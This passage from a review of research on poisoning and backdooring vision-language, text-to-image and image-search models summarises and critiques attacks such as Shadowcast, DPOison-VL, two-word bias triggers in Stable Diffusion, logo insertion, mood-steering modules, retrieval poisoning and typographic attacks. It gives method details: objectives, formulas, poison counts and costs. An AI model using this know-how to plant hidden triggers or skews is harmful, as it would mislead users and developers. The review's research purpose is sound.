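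Guo and colleagues also dispute that Shadowcast's changes are invisible, and show examples with noise in the background. They have a competing method to promote, but Xu and colleagues' ratings can't settle the dispute because the evaluators judged the assistant's answers, not the poisoned photographs.

CBV plants a backdoor whose trigger is a faint pattern laid over an image. An image generator makes each poisoned picture by redrawing the most important part of a clean one, so that it looks natural but has some of the features of a picture with the trigger. The caption is unchanged. The attack succeeded over 80% of the time on four assistants, about as often as attacks that also falsify the captions. However, the planted behaviour was crude, such as describing people as a dog, and it appears only if the attacker can get the pattern into the picture a user submits. Shadowcast doesn't need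 this access, because any ordinary photograph of the right subject triggers it.

*DPOison-VL* (Jian and Yang, October 2026) extended image-only poisoning to a later stage of training. Developers often finish training an assistant by giving it pairs of answers to the same question about an image and teaching it to favour the one marked as better. In the poisoned examples, only the image has changed, and the answer marked as better really is better.

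It may seem odd that a correct preference can teach a wrong answer. Every training example moves the model's parameters in some direction, and that direction depends on the image as well as the text. Jian and Yang first worked out how the parameters would have to move for the model to favour the wrong answer about unaltered photographs. They measured this with a margin:

margin = average over target photographs of [score of the correct answer − score of the attacker's answer]

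A negative margin means that the model prefers the attacker's answer. The researchers then adjusted the poisoned images so that training on them would move the parameters as closely as possible in the direction that lowers the margin, and kept the examples that lowered it most. The method reached up to 98% success with 2% of the preference data poisoned, on tasks that included Shadowcast's task of making a model confuse Trump with Biden.

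This attack requires the full weights of the model that the victim starts from, whereas Shadowcast requires only the encoder. Both are available for open models. The attacker also has to get examples into a developer's preference data, which is plausible when developers combine datasets from several contributors.

### Two ordinary words as a trigger

In *Backdooring Bias (B^2) into Stable Diffusion Models*, Naseh, Roh and colleagues (2025) made the most direct attempt to plant a social skew. They changed who appears in generated pictures when a prompt contains two ordinary words. In one version of the attack, a prompt with "doctor" and "reading" produces mostly dark-skinned doctors. The pictures still match the prompt, and a single picture of a dark-skinned doctor gives no reason for suspicion, so the skew is visible only across many pictures.

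*Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models* (2024), an earlier version of the same study, explains how the team made the poisoned pairs. A language model wrote prompts that contained both the trigger words and the feature to be planted, and the commercial generator Midjourney produced the images. The team then deleted the planted feature from each prompt and used the remaining text as the caption. For example, the caption for a picture of a dark-skinned doctor reading describes a doctor reading, which is accurate but omits skin colour.

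Because the poisoned captions name no gender, the image-caption pairs remain plausible. About 78% of the pairs the team generated passed a CLIP similarity threshold of 0.3, the one LAION used. Filtering that would stop most crude image swaps would let those that passed through. Omitting gender also places the poison where it should have the most effect, since Seshadri and colleagues found that prompts that name no gender draw mainly on captions that name none.

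For each attack, the team fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.0 or the larger Stable Diffusion XL on 400 poisoned pairs, 400 clean pairs containing only the first word, and 400 clean pairs containing only the second. The clean pairs were meant to teach the model to produce the planted feature only when both words appear.

The researchers generated the poisoned samples because real examples were too rare to collect. In LAION-400M, only 20 of the 791 images with both "doctor" and "reading" in their captions show a dark-skinned doctor. Only seven captions contain both "professor" and "cinematic", and none of their images shows a woman.

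Image generators have made poisoned image-text pairs cheap to produce. Naseh and colleagues estimated that generating about 500 images, enough for 400 to pass the filter, would cost $10 to $15, plus $2.80 for the language model. The total is roughly $13 to $18, though the published version gives $10 to $15. Neither figure includes the cost of getting the pairs into someone else's training data, which is harder than producing them.

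### What the planted skews looked like

The first test generated 1,000 pictures per attack from one fixed prompt, such as "A photo of a doctor reading a book". Between 74% and 100% of the pictures had the planted feature. These rates are high, but they are a poor guide to ordinary use because real users word their requests in many ways. Without the rate for an unpoisoned model, they also don't show how much the attack added.

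For each attack, the second test ran 300 prompts of different lengths through both the poisoned model and a clean one, with 20 pictures for each prompt. Each table cell gives the share of pictures with the planted feature, first for the clean model and then for the poisoned one. The first three attacks were on Stable Diffusion XL and the others on Stable Diffusion 2.0.

| Trigger words | Planted feature | Both words | First word only | Second word only |
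|---|---|---|---|---|
| president, writing | Bald, with a red tie | 12.0% → 64.6% | 8.5% → 18.6% | 0.3% → 1.0% |
| professor, cinematic | Woman | 8.6% → 68.5% | 14.7% → 59.7% | 15.8% → 37.9% |
| Chinese, eating | Old person | 43.9% → 68.8% | 32.1% → 42.6% | 23.1% → 29.8% |
| president, writing | Yellow wall | 13.5% → 50.2% | 19.4% → 20.4% | 20.4% → 22.9% |
| doctor, reading | Dark-skinned person | 18.2% → 80.8% | 16.6% → 33.9% | 9.8% → 31.1% |
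| Einstein, writing | Top hat | 6.9% → 47.4% | 7.8% → 13.4% | 5.4% → 6.4% |

Every attack worked, though less completely than with fixed prompts. The abstract of the 2024 version gives the increase as four to eight times, but two of the six cases fell below that range. The yellow wall became 3.7 times as common, and old people only 1.6 times.

An attack's success rate can overstate its effect if the clean model's output isn't reported too. The poisoned model drew an old person in 68.8% of its pictures of Chinese people eating, but the clean model already did so in 43.9%, so the attack added about 25 percentage points. The attack on professors had a similar success rate, 68.5%, but added 60 points.

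The trigger was designed to require two words, but either word alone also skewed the images. After the attack on professors, a prompt with "professor" but not "cinematic" produced images of women 59.7% of the time, almost as often as a prompt with both words. The share of dark-skinned people doubled for "doctor" alone and tripled for "reading" alone. The 400 clean pairs for each word did not prevent this, although adding more of them reduced the effect.

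In these six cases, the gender and skin-colour skews spread most to prompts with only one of the two words, while the yellow wall and the top hat appeared mostly in prompts with both. Prompts with neither word were barely affected. Perhaps a model readily attaches a person's appearance to the noun that names the person, but six attacks on two models are too few to tell. The spread helps an attacker by exposing more users to the skew, but it also gives a defender who tests single words a better chance of finding it.

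*When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers* (2026) suggests that this kind of spread may be common. It reports that backdoors planted in the text encoder distort how a model treats related concepts even when the trigger is absent. Standard backdoor tests would miss this because they mainly check whether the trigger works and whether the pictures still look good.

### How often users would set it off

Naseh and colleagues argue that people will type the trigger words by accident. *AutoDebias*, a 2025 study of how to remove such skews, repeats the concern and gives "president" and "writing" as an example of words that ordinary users might combine.

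People ask image generators for professors and for cinematic pictures, but apparently seldom for both at once. The team searched two large collections of prompts that people had typed into image generators, one containing millions, and found too few with both words to use for testing. They therefore had a language model write all the test prompts that contain both words. An attacker could choose a more popular pair, but would then have more genuine captions to outweigh.

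This workaround also makes the attack more likely to succeed in the test. A language model wrote both the poisoned captions and the test prompts, so the test prompts may resemble the captions more than real users' prompts would.

The labels are another source of uncertainty. LLaVA, a vision-language model, labelled each picture by answering a yes-or-no question about whether it had the planted feature. People who checked 500 pictures agreed with LLaVA on 97.6% of them for race and 90.4% for the top hat. But for race, LLaVA was asked only whether the picture showed a dark-skinned person, so a picture of a doctor reading a chart to a dark-skinned patient would count, whatever the doctor's skin color. This problem affects the clean and poisoned models alike, so the increase is probably real even if the exact rates are off.

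The team measured how well the pictures match the prompts and found almost no difference between the clean and poisoned models. They did not test whether people notice the skew, but reasoned that users overlook other details when a picture contains what they asked for. That is likely true of a single picture. Someone who generates twenty pictures of professors and gets fourteen women might well notice, though they could easily attribute it to a developer's attempt at balance.

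The method used to plant a bias can also correct one. Fine-tuning on pictures of female professors, with captions that don't mention gender, is a sensible way to correct a generator that draws men 91% of the time. Naseh and colleagues acknowledge this use. Whether the change is an attack depends on who decided to make it and whether the developer and users know about it.

### Skews that need no trigger, and attacks that need no data

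An attacker who wants to reach as many people as possible may prefer an attack that needs no trigger. *Silent Branding Attack* (2025) describes training images with company logos blended into the scene. A generator trained on them adds the logo to its own pictures without any trigger in the prompt. The study tested eight logos that the model had not seen before and six real ones. A logo is not a social skew, but the generator picks it up the same way it picks up ordinary bias.

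In *Implicit Bias Injection Attacks against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) changed the mood of generated pictures rather than a feature that a label could name. Their attack inserts a small module into a trained image generator, between the text encoder and the part that draws the picture, and leaves the training data unchanged.

To build the module, they had a language model write 200 neutral prompts about everyday scenes and a second version of each with gloomy adjectives added. They encoded both sets and averaged the difference:

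v = average of [vector of gloomy prompt − vector of neutral prompt]

Adding v to the vector of any new prompt makes the picture gloomier. An amount that works for one prompt spoils the picture for another, so a small network scales v to suit each prompt. The effect varies with the scene, so a girl's expression might become more serious or a landscape more depressing.

An assistant compared each altered picture with the original from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and judged 80.2% of the altered pictures more negative. The figure was 14.4% for pairs of ordinary pictures from the same prompt. A cheerful version of the attack raised the share judged more positive from 6.7% to 83.7%. The effect was much weaker on the larger Stable Diffusion XL, where the negative share rose by 33 percentage points and the positive share by 14.

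Unlike most of these studies, this one asked people about the pictures. The 24 participants each saw 20 pairs of pictures, one altered and one original. When asked which was more negative, they chose the altered picture 67.3% of the time and the original 8.9%, and were otherwise unsure. When asked which was more likely to contain a planted bias, they chose the two about equally often (35.8% altered, 35.7% original). They noticed the difference in mood but did not see it as tampering. When Huang and colleagues simply added gloomy adjectives to the prompt, participants picked the altered picture as biased 57.5% of the time.

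The study is small, and it compares pictures side by side, which users rarely do. It also concerns a different attacker, because someone has to install the module. That could be an insider, a company that runs an image service, or a person who shares a modified model online. Inspecting the training data would not reveal the module, and Huang and colleagues point out that a company could switch it on for some users and not for others.

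Two 2026 studies also differ in whether they alter the model or the data. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* edits the weights of a finished model so that the backdoor responds to a range of meanings instead of a particular word. This avoids defences that test possible trigger words one by one. *Towards Human-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* poisons training pairs by adding faint noise to the images and rewording the captions with synonyms and a different sentence structure, and this rewording is the trigger. The abstract calls this the first clean-label backdoor for text-to-image models, but that depends on how "clean-label" is defined, because the images and captions in the pairs made by Naseh and colleagues also match.

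The attacks differ in what the attacker alters, what sets them off and what they plant:

| Attack | What the attacker alters | What sets it off | Planted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Training images and captions | An ordinary photograph of the subject | A wrong name or a slanted description |
| Guo and colleagues | Training images only | A faint pattern in the user's image | A false description |
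| Jian and Yang | Images in preference data | An ordinary photograph of the subject | A wrong answer |
| Naseh and colleagues | Training images and captions | Two ordinary words | A skew in who or what appears |
| *Silent Branding Attack* | Training images | Nothing in particular | A logo |
| *Towards Human-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* | Training images and captions | A reworded prompt | Harmful pictures |
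| Huang and colleagues | The finished model | Any prompt | A change of mood |
| *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* | The finished model | A range of meanings | Content the attacker chose |

### From fine-tuning to full training

The evidence for planted skews comes from fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues, Jian and Yang, and Naseh and colleagues all started with a finished open model and trained it further on a fairly small dataset. This is realistic, since many people adapt open models using data they find online, but fine-tuning is much easier to attack than the initial training on hundreds of millions of image-text pairs.

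In Naseh and colleagues' main experiments, 400 of the 1,200 training pairs were poisoned, or a third of the data. They trained Stable Diffusion XL for 50 passes through this set. Someone who posts pictures for a web crawler to find cannot control either the share of poisoned data or the number of passes.

The team also tested smaller shares by mixing the same 400 poisoned pairs into fine-tuning sets of 10,000 to 200,000 pairs, for the attacks on doctors and on Einstein. Even in the largest set, where the poison made up 0.2%, the planted feature remained much more common than in the clean model. This is the best evidence that an outsider's contribution could matter, although 200,000 pairs is only 0.05% of LAION-400M.

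At full scale, choosing two words could help an attacker, because "doctor" and "reading" appear together much less often than a common word like "engineer" appears alone. Adding 400 image-caption pairs to LAION-400M, about 0.0001% of the dataset, would raise the number of captions with both words from 791 to 1,191, so the poison would make up a third of them. The share of their pictures showing dark-skinned doctors would rise from 2.5% to 35%.

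Naseh and colleagues say that Nightshade, an earlier attack by Shan and colleagues that makes a generator draw the wrong thing, exploits the same fact. Any one concept has few examples, however large the dataset. It is unknown whether the captions containing both words would determine the skew, because the model also learns about doctors from every other caption that mentions one. The skew's spread from word pairs to single words suggests that a model doesn't learn the two separately, and in full training thousands of ordinary examples of doctors could dilute the planted ones.

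For assistants, too, it is unclear whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data. In the Shadowcast experiment, 50 poisoned examples made up 1.4% of the data. For a fine-tuning set of a million examples, 50 would still be enough if the number matters, but the attacker would need 14,000 if the share does. Xu and colleagues varied the amount of poison but kept the clean data the same, so their results are consistent with both possibilities.

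Carlini and colleagues planted wrong labels in a full training run, but nobody appears to have done the same with a social skew. The cost of training partly explains this, and Naseh and colleagues give it as their reason for fine-tuning.

The attackers in these experiments also often have more power than an outsider. *Injecting Bias in Text-To-Image Models via Composite-Trigger Backdoors* (Naseh, Roh and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the study, lists four possible attackers: an insider, the company that offers the model, someone who posts pictures for a crawler to collect, and someone who uploads a poisoned model to a sharing site. According to the paper, the attacker directly controls training in every scenario except the crawler one. The fine-tuning experiments carry out the same attack as someone who uploads a poisoned model, so their results apply directly to that scenario.

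### Whether existing bias makes planting easier

One concern is that a model's inherited skews could make attacks easier. A generator that already draws most engineers as men might need very little poisoned data to draw them all as men. A strong existing skew might instead leave an attacker with little to add.

*Practical, Generalizable and Robust Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains the clearest statement about how learned associations affect an attack. The attack was meant to make an everyday word such as "cat" produce an unrelated picture of the attacker's choice. Dai and colleagues explain that this is difficult because the attack has to override what the model learned from the many cats it has seen. They altered the target pictures imperceptibly so that CLIP would place them closer to the prompt, and ten poisoned examples were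 then enough for over 90% success. If associations that oppose the attack make it harder, those that agree with it should make it easier. But Dai and colleagues offer the difficulty of overriding associations as a reason for their design, and they planted a fixed picture rather than a skew.

The results for old people in Naseh and colleagues' study seem to point the other way, since the attack that began with the largest existing share achieved the smallest increase. This is partly an effect of the arithmetic. A feature that starts at 43.9% can't grow to more than 2.3 times its share, whereas one that starts at 8.6% can grow almost twelvefold. A fairer measure is how much of the remaining room the attack used:

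(poisoned share − clean share) / (100% − clean share)

For old people this is 24.9 / 56.1, or 44%. It is also 44% for the top hat, which started at 6.9%, and 42% for the yellow wall. By this measure, the existing skew made little difference.

The attacks on doctors and professors achieved the largest share of the possible shift (77% and 66%), and both went against the existing skew. The clean model drew few dark-skinned doctors and few female professors, and fine-tuning on 400 poisoned pairs reversed that. Inherited skew therefore doesn't protect a model against this much poison, though it might against smaller amounts.

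None of these comparisons isolates the effect of existing bias. The six attacks differ in their words, their planted features and, in some cases, the model, and a top hat may be harder to draw reliably than a woman. The video-game task in Shadowcast has the same problem, because the other persuasion task differed in subject as well as starting point.

A proper test would plant opposite skews in copies of the same model, such as female professors in one and male professors in the other, using equal numbers of poisoned pairs. The numbers would have to be small, so that neither attack overwhelms the model, and the test would have to use occupations whose existing skew can still shift either way. Naseh and colleagues varied the number of poisoned pairs from 50 to 1,600, but only for dark-skinned doctors and for Einstein in a top hat, and only in one direction.

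## Experiments that skew image search by adding images to its database

To skew a model through training, an attacker has to get pictures into the data before a developer trains on it. An attacker can also skew image search without changing the model, by adding pictures to the collection being searched. The search system ranks pictures by their similarity to the query, so an added picture can rank first if it is more similar to the query than the others.

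Altered images can outrank ordinary ones in search results. *Towards Making a Trojan-horse Attack on Text-to-Image Retrieval* (2022) describes hiding the alteration in QR codes on advertising images, so that the adverts come up in searches for a chosen word such as "cow". *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (2023) describes images that can each rank first for many different searches, and suggests that an attacker could get them into a database by posting them where crawlers would collect them or by uploading them through a web form. Users would probably notice an advert or a strange-looking image among their results. FairLess, an attack by Lazzaro and colleagues, instead makes the search return a picture that fits the request except for the person's gender or skin tone.

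### How the attack works on one query

Suppose the attacker wants to spoil searches for "a female soccer player". They search a labelled collection for the picture of a man that best fits those words, then alter it slightly:

maximise the sum, over several phrasings q, of similarity(q, x′), with every pixel value of x′ within 4/255 of the original picture

Here x′ is the altered picture. The limit is half the one used in Shadowcast, so a person sees an ordinary photograph of a man playing football. The model scores the picture as a closer match to the words than the genuine photographs of women, so it ranks first.

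The attacker can't know exactly what a user will type, so the sum covers several phrasings. In the main tests, the team used one MSCOCO caption as the user's query and optimised the picture for other captions of the same photograph.

### The databases and the measures

The team built gender databases of 3,000 labeled MSCOCO pictures and skin-tone databases of 975. The skin-tone databases are smaller because only 683 of the available pictures show darker-skinned people. Men made up 30%, 50% or 70% of each gender database, and darker-skinned people made up the same shares of each skin-tone database. Each test used 500 captions as queries, half from each group, and the team repeated it with three different draws of captions.

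A query belongs to the group of the person in its own photograph, even if the caption doesn't mention gender or skin tone. For the first k results, the measures are:

accuracy = share of queries whose own photograph is among the results

attribute match = average share of results that show the same group as the query's photograph

attack success = share of queries with an altered picture among the results

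The gap in each measure is the absolute difference between the two groups. If 50% of women's queries and 40% of men's bring up the right photograph, the accuracy gap is 10 percentage points.

The systems included CLIP, BLIP-2 and two versions of CLIP that other researchers had trained to be less biased.

### Skew before any attack

With an evenly split database, differences between groups come mainly from the model. CLIP ranked the right photograph first for 29.2% of the gender queries, with a gap of only 1.6 points between women and men. It did so for 41.4% of the skin-tone queries, with a 10.1-point advantage for lighter-skinned people. BLIP-2 ranked the right photograph first for 72.1% of the skin-tone queries, with a gap of 5.6 points.

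Changing the database's composition mostly affected attribute match. Among CLIP's first five results, the skin-tone gap was 2.7 points when the database was split evenly between lighter- and darker-skinned people. It rose to 27.6 points in favour of lighter-skinned people when they made up 70% of the database, and to 33.9 points in favour of darker-skinned people when they made up 70%.

The database's 70/30 split can produce a large gap on its own. Results picked at random would match the majority's queries 70% of the time and the minority's 30%, a gap of 40 points. Even a search that always found the right photograph and filled the other four places at random would have a gap of 32 points. For the skin-tone queries, whose captions seldom mention skin, a result showing someone with a different skin tone isn't necessarily a mistake. Accuracy is a better measure of whether the search serves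 one group worse.

The database's composition also affected accuracy. When 70% of the images showed men, CLIP's top-five accuracy advantage on queries about women grew from 3.3 to 11.3 points. Lazzaro and colleagues explain that the correct picture of a woman then had fewer pictures of other women to compete with. A particular picture from a minority group can therefore be easier to find even though the group appears less often overall.

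### What the debiased models changed

One of the debiased models, CLIP-DEB, comes from Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP*. They found that earlier methods often damaged the match between images and text by removing bias from only one of the two or treating the biases in both as the same. Their method first aligns the biased parts of the image and text vectors, then removes those parts.

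In the balanced gender database, CLIP-DEB was nearly as accurate as CLIP, but its attribute-match gap among the first five results was 10.6 points, compared with CLIP's 3.7. It seems to have swapped one skew for another. Its results leaned towards women, which widened the gap when women were the majority (31.6 points, compared with 23.6 for CLIP) and narrowed it when men were (11.6, compared with 15.1).

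The other model, FairCLIP, had a skin-tone accuracy gap of only 1.1 points in the balanced database. But it ranked the right photograph first 18.0% of the time, less than half as often as CLIP, and such low accuracy limits how large the gap can be. Lazzaro and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to debiasing. Another possible cause is FairCLIP's training data, which consisted of eye scans and clinical notes for diagnosing glaucoma. Distinguishing between these causes would require testing a version of CLIP trained on the same data without the fairness objective. Bakker, Bernardy and colleagues (2025), in *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"*, could not reproduce FairCLIP's claimed gains in fairness and accuracy even on the medical task, so its results here are weak evidence about debiasing in general.

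### One altered picture per query

The team then added one altered picture for each query, always showing the opposite group. These are the results for the balanced gender database:

| System | Right photograph first, no attack | Altered picture first | Right photograph first, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 29.2% | 99.2% | 0.0% |
| CLIP-DEB | 28.5% | 99.7% | 0.0% |
| FairCLIP | 24.1% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
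| BLIP-2, cosine similarity | 59.7% | 77.1% | 10.6% |
| BLIP-2, matching score | 64.7% | 14.7% | 53.7% |

Debiasing gave no protection, which is unsurprising because neither method was designed to resist altered images and the attacker could optimise against the debiased model directly.

BLIP-2 can rank pictures by cosine similarity or by a separate score that estimates whether an image and a text match. In the last row, the attacker optimised for cosine similarity while the system used the matching score. Success at rank one fell to 14.7%, although the altered picture still reached the first five results for 73.0% of queries. The matching score is public too, so an attacker who knew about it could try optimising for it.

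The choice of starting picture also matters. *Poison once, fool many* describes Collisio, an earlier attack by Lazzaro and colleagues on which FairLess is based. Collisio starts from a random picture unrelated to the query. In a database of 5,000 MSCOCO images, it reached rank one for 94% of queries on CLIP but only about 24% on BLIP-2, and about 2% when BLIP-2 used the matching score. Evidently, almost any picture works against CLIP after a small alteration, while an attack on BLIP-2 works better with a picture that already fits the query.

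A user who looks at several results would be less affected than an automated system that takes only the top one, such as an assistant that looks up a picture before answering. With one altered picture in the database, CLIP's first five results still included the right photograph for 49.2% of queries, compared with 52.9% before.

### Whether the attack amplifies bias

The strong version of the attack reduced demographic disparities by the paper's own measures, although according to the abstract the attack "further amplifies demographic disparities". In the balanced skin-tone database, CLIP's accuracy gap fell from 10.1 points to 0.2 because it almost never ranked the right photograph first for either group. The attribute-match gap at rank one also disappeared, since nearly every query returned someone from the wrong group.

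The symmetrical design explains much of this. The team attacked women's queries with pictures of men and men's queries with pictures of women, and did the same for skin tone. A prejudiced attacker would attack only one group. If they spoiled every search for darker-skinned people, CLIP's accuracy would be close to zero for that group and about 46% for the other. This estimate assumes that the added pictures don't disturb other searches. In the Collisio experiments, one added picture lowered CLIP's accuracy on unrelated queries only from 31.2% to 30.1%, but hundreds could do more damage.

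Lazzaro and colleagues also tried a much weaker alteration, to see which group suffers more when the attack often fails. They limited the total change to the picture, measured as the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes, to 0.05, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. That limit allows a shift of one step on the usual 256-step scale in only about 160 of the roughly 150,000 colour values CLIP receives. Saving the picture as an ordinary file would probably erase much of the alteration, so this version is more useful for comparing groups than as a realistic attack.

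For skin tone, the weak attack did increase the disparity. The figures for each group below follow from the reported averages and gaps, since the groups have equal numbers of queries:

| CLIP, balanced skin-tone database | Lighter-skinned | Darker-skinned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right photograph first, no attack | 46.5% | 36.4% | 10.1 points |
| Right photograph first, weak attack | 34.1% | 17.6% | 16.5 points |
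| Altered picture first, weak attack | 46.1% | 62.8% | 16.7 points |

Queries about darker-skinned people lost about half their accuracy, and those about lighter-skinned people lost about a quarter. The gaps varied by several points between draws of captions, but their direction was consistent. The accuracy gap grew in all three databases for both versions of CLIP tested and for CLIP-DEB.

The weak attack did not have this effect for gender. In the balanced database, CLIP's accuracy gap between women and men shrank from 1.6 points to 0.2, and the attack succeeded about equally often for both. In the uneven databases, it succeeded more often against whichever gender was in the minority. The claim that these attacks amplify bias therefore holds for skin tone under a partly successful attack, but not in general.

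Even the skin-tone result may be partly due to how the team chose the pictures. According to the results section, they came from the search database, but according to the description of the data, they came from the full labelled collection, which has 5,894 pictures of lighter-skinned people and 683 of darker-skinned people. With that collection, the attacker would have had almost nine times as many pictures to choose from when attacking queries about darker-skinned people, and so could usually have found a closer match. The gap in attack success stayed between 15 and 18 points however the team split the database, which would be odd if the split had also determined which pictures the attacker could choose from.

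The weak attack's success rates also need a baseline. CLIP already ranked a wrong photograph first for 59% of the skin-tone queries. If that photograph showed the opposite group, it may have been the picture the attacker chose, and a barely altered copy would count as a success. Adding the same pictures unaltered would show how much the alteration contributes. *FAIRP* (2026), a study of attacks on image databases that supply evidence to AI assistants, includes such a check on three examples, and neither the unaltered pictures nor ones with random noise ranked high enough to compete.

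The paper's statistical tests don't settle the question either. Under attack, CLIP's accuracy gap at rank one was distinguishable from zero in 76% of the skin-tone settings and 24% of the gender settings. But the tests check only whether a gap exists, not whether the attack widened it. They also treat captions of the same photograph as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

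### Five altered pictures per query

An attacker can mislead someone browsing the results by adding enough pictures to fill the first page. With five strongly altered pictures added per query, CLIP almost never returned the right photograph in its first five results.

The weak alteration again affected the two skin-tone groups unequally. In the balanced database, the share of queries that returned the right photograph in the first five results fell from 69.1% to 48.0%, and the accuracy gap between the groups grew from 7.2 to 18.5 points. A single weakly altered picture had left that gap almost unchanged, at 7.1 points. The gender gap went from 3.3 to 2.9 points.

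The paper reports a 52.0% success rate for this attack on the skin-tone queries. It counts any query as a success if the right photograph is missing from the first five results, which was already true of 30.9% of queries before the attack. The attack therefore raised this rate by about 21 percentage points.

### Compressing the pictures

JPEG compression discards fine detail, including some of the attacker's changes. As a defence, Lazzaro and colleagues compressed every picture before encoding it. These are the results for CLIP against one strongly altered picture per query, in the balanced databases:

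| JPEG quality | Attack success, gender | Attack success, skin tone | Accuracy, skin tone | Accuracy gap, skin tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 99.2% | 99.4% | 0.2% | 0.2 points |
| 99 | 88.9% | 92.4% | 3.7% | 2.8 points |
| 94 | 61.9% | 71.5% | 14.3% | 10.1 points |
| 89 | 44.3% | 57.8% | 21.0% | 12.7 points |

At the defence's strongest setting, CLIP recovered about half its original accuracy on the skin-tone queries. Accuracy recovered more for one group than the other, leaving a gap slightly above the 10.1 points measured without an attack. An operator who monitored only this gap would conclude that the defence had made the system less fair, although it had improved accuracy for both groups.

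Compression reduces accuracy only slightly in normal use. In the Collisio experiments, it lowered CLIP's accuracy on the larger MSCOCO database from 31.2% to 29.5% at quality 89, and hardly at all at the milder settings. An attacker who knows about the compression could include it when optimising the picture, but neither study tested this.

The Collisio study also tested two versions of CLIP trained to resist altered images. The more resistant version kept the attack's success at rank one below 20%, even when the attacker could change pixel values by up to 16/255, four times the limit in FairLess. But it found the right photograph less often than the other version (31.8% versus 36.2%), which suggests that the extra resistance reduces search accuracy.

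### What the attacker has to know

FairLess is a white-box attack, so it best fits a search engine built on an unmodified public model. The results for BLIP-2's matching score suggest that a company with a private model or extra ranking rules would be harder to attack.

The databases were also tiny. A real collection may hold millions of pictures, so a tailored picture would compete with many more close matches, but the strong attack on CLIP succeeded so easily that a larger collection might not stop it. Attacks succeeded more often with the best-fitting picture than with the fifth or twentieth best, so an attacker who has to find their own pictures may do worse than the researchers did. Each attack targets one narrow request, because the queries are captions of particular photographs. Skewing a broad search such as "chief executive" might require many pictures and many phrasings.

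An earlier experiment required much less knowledge of the system. For *Subverting Fair Image Search with Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, Ghosh, Jagielski and Wilson attacked a search engine that reorders its results to balance the people shown. Without knowing the search model or the reordering method, they trained a generator to alter pictures so that public face classifiers would misclassify people's skin tone or gender. The alterations also caused errors in the reordering step.

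They measured the effect through attention, a weight given to each result that falls steeply down the list. When the attacker controlled 20% of the relevant images, the change in attention for lighter-skinned men was about 30 percentage points more favourable than for the group that fared worst. When all the relevant images were altered, the difference exceeded 50 points for some list lengths. The relevance of the results changed by at most 0.7%, so a check of search quality would not reveal the attack.

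Lighter-skinned men gained whichever way the attacker falsified skin tone, and the attack could not be used to favour a minority. If the system misclassifies some lighter-skinned people as darker-skinned, it promotes them to balance the results. It underestimates the number of darker-skinned people if it misclassifies some of them as lighter-skinned, and so promotes fewer of them.

This is better evidence than FairLess provides that an outsider could push search results in one social direction, though it comes from only three searches ("tennis player", "person eating pizza" and "person at table"). Those searches returned between 75 and 131 pictures each, so 20% was 15 to 26 altered pictures. On a large site, the same share of the results for a popular search could be thousands of pictures.

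## Experiments that exploit learned associations by altering the input

An attacker without access to the training data or image database can still change the image or prompt given to a system. If the model relies on a spurious correlation, adding the misleading feature can be enough to change its answer.

### Written labels that override the object

The simplest thing to add to an image is a word. OpenAI's researchers noticed that CLIP had learned to recognize written words and was using them to classify the pictures they appeared in. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reports that some units inside the model respond to one idea in several forms. One responds to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and Spider-Man. Another responds to both piggy banks and the characters "$$$". According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Multimodal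 neurons*, activating that unit can make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank.

The researchers called these "typographic attacks" and noted that they require only pen and paper. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* describes the best-known example, in which CLIP identified an apple as an iPod because the apple had a handwritten note saying "iPod" on it.

### Why models trust visible text

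*Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* reports that, across nearly two billion image-caption pairs in LAION-2B, 55% of the images contain text, and the captions of 61% of those images repeat at least one visible word. About 15% of all caption words also appear in the image, or 30% if near-matches are included to allow for errors by the text-recognition software. A model can therefore match many book covers and posters to their captions by reading them, without recognising anything they depict.

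Filtering with CLIP favours pairs whose captions repeat text visible in the picture. Painting over that text lowered the average similarity between pictures and captions from 0.336 to 0.297, while painting over randomly placed areas lowered it only to 0.326. Visible text thus adds about 0.03, which could lift a pair from 0.27 to 0.30, past LAION-2B's threshold of 0.28. Repeated words are less common in CC12M, a set of web pairs selected by fixed rules instead of CLIP, but 6% of its caption words still exactly match a word in the picture. This repetition therefore starts with how people caption images on the web, and filtering probably increases it.

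To test the effect on models, the researchers trained small ones on different sets of three million image-caption pairs. A model trained only on pictures containing text recognised 7% of the objects in a standard test, compared with 23% for one trained on pictures without text, but it was better at matching written words. The captions mattered more than the text in the pictures. A model trained on pictures with text scored 19% when the captions repeated none of that text, and 2% when they took at least half their words from it. Because the researchers changed the data and retrained the models, this is stronger evidence of cause than the correlations between LAION's demographic skews and those of finished models.

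The ability to read text in images is also useful. In the same study, models first trained on pictures with text later answered questions about signs and labels more accurately (19% correct versus 14%). A developer who removed all such pictures would lose some of that ability.

### How newer models score

Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, photographed objects next to sticky notes bearing unrelated handwritten words, such as a clock with a note saying "taxi". The collection has 1,162 photographs, 660 kinds of object and 206 words or phrases. The team also made a copy of each photograph in which a patch of the note's own colour hides the writing. Each model had to choose between the object and the written word. Across 99 models of the CLIP type, accuracy was on average 26 percentage points lower with the writing visible. These are some of the individual results:

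| Model | Writing hidden | Writing visible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP, ViT-L-14-336 | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13 billion parameters | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion parameters | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90 billion parameters | 98.9% | 71.0% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

OpenAI's CLIP chose the written word over the right answer about two thirds of the time. The test makes this mistake easy because it offers only these two answers, so guessing would produce it half the time.

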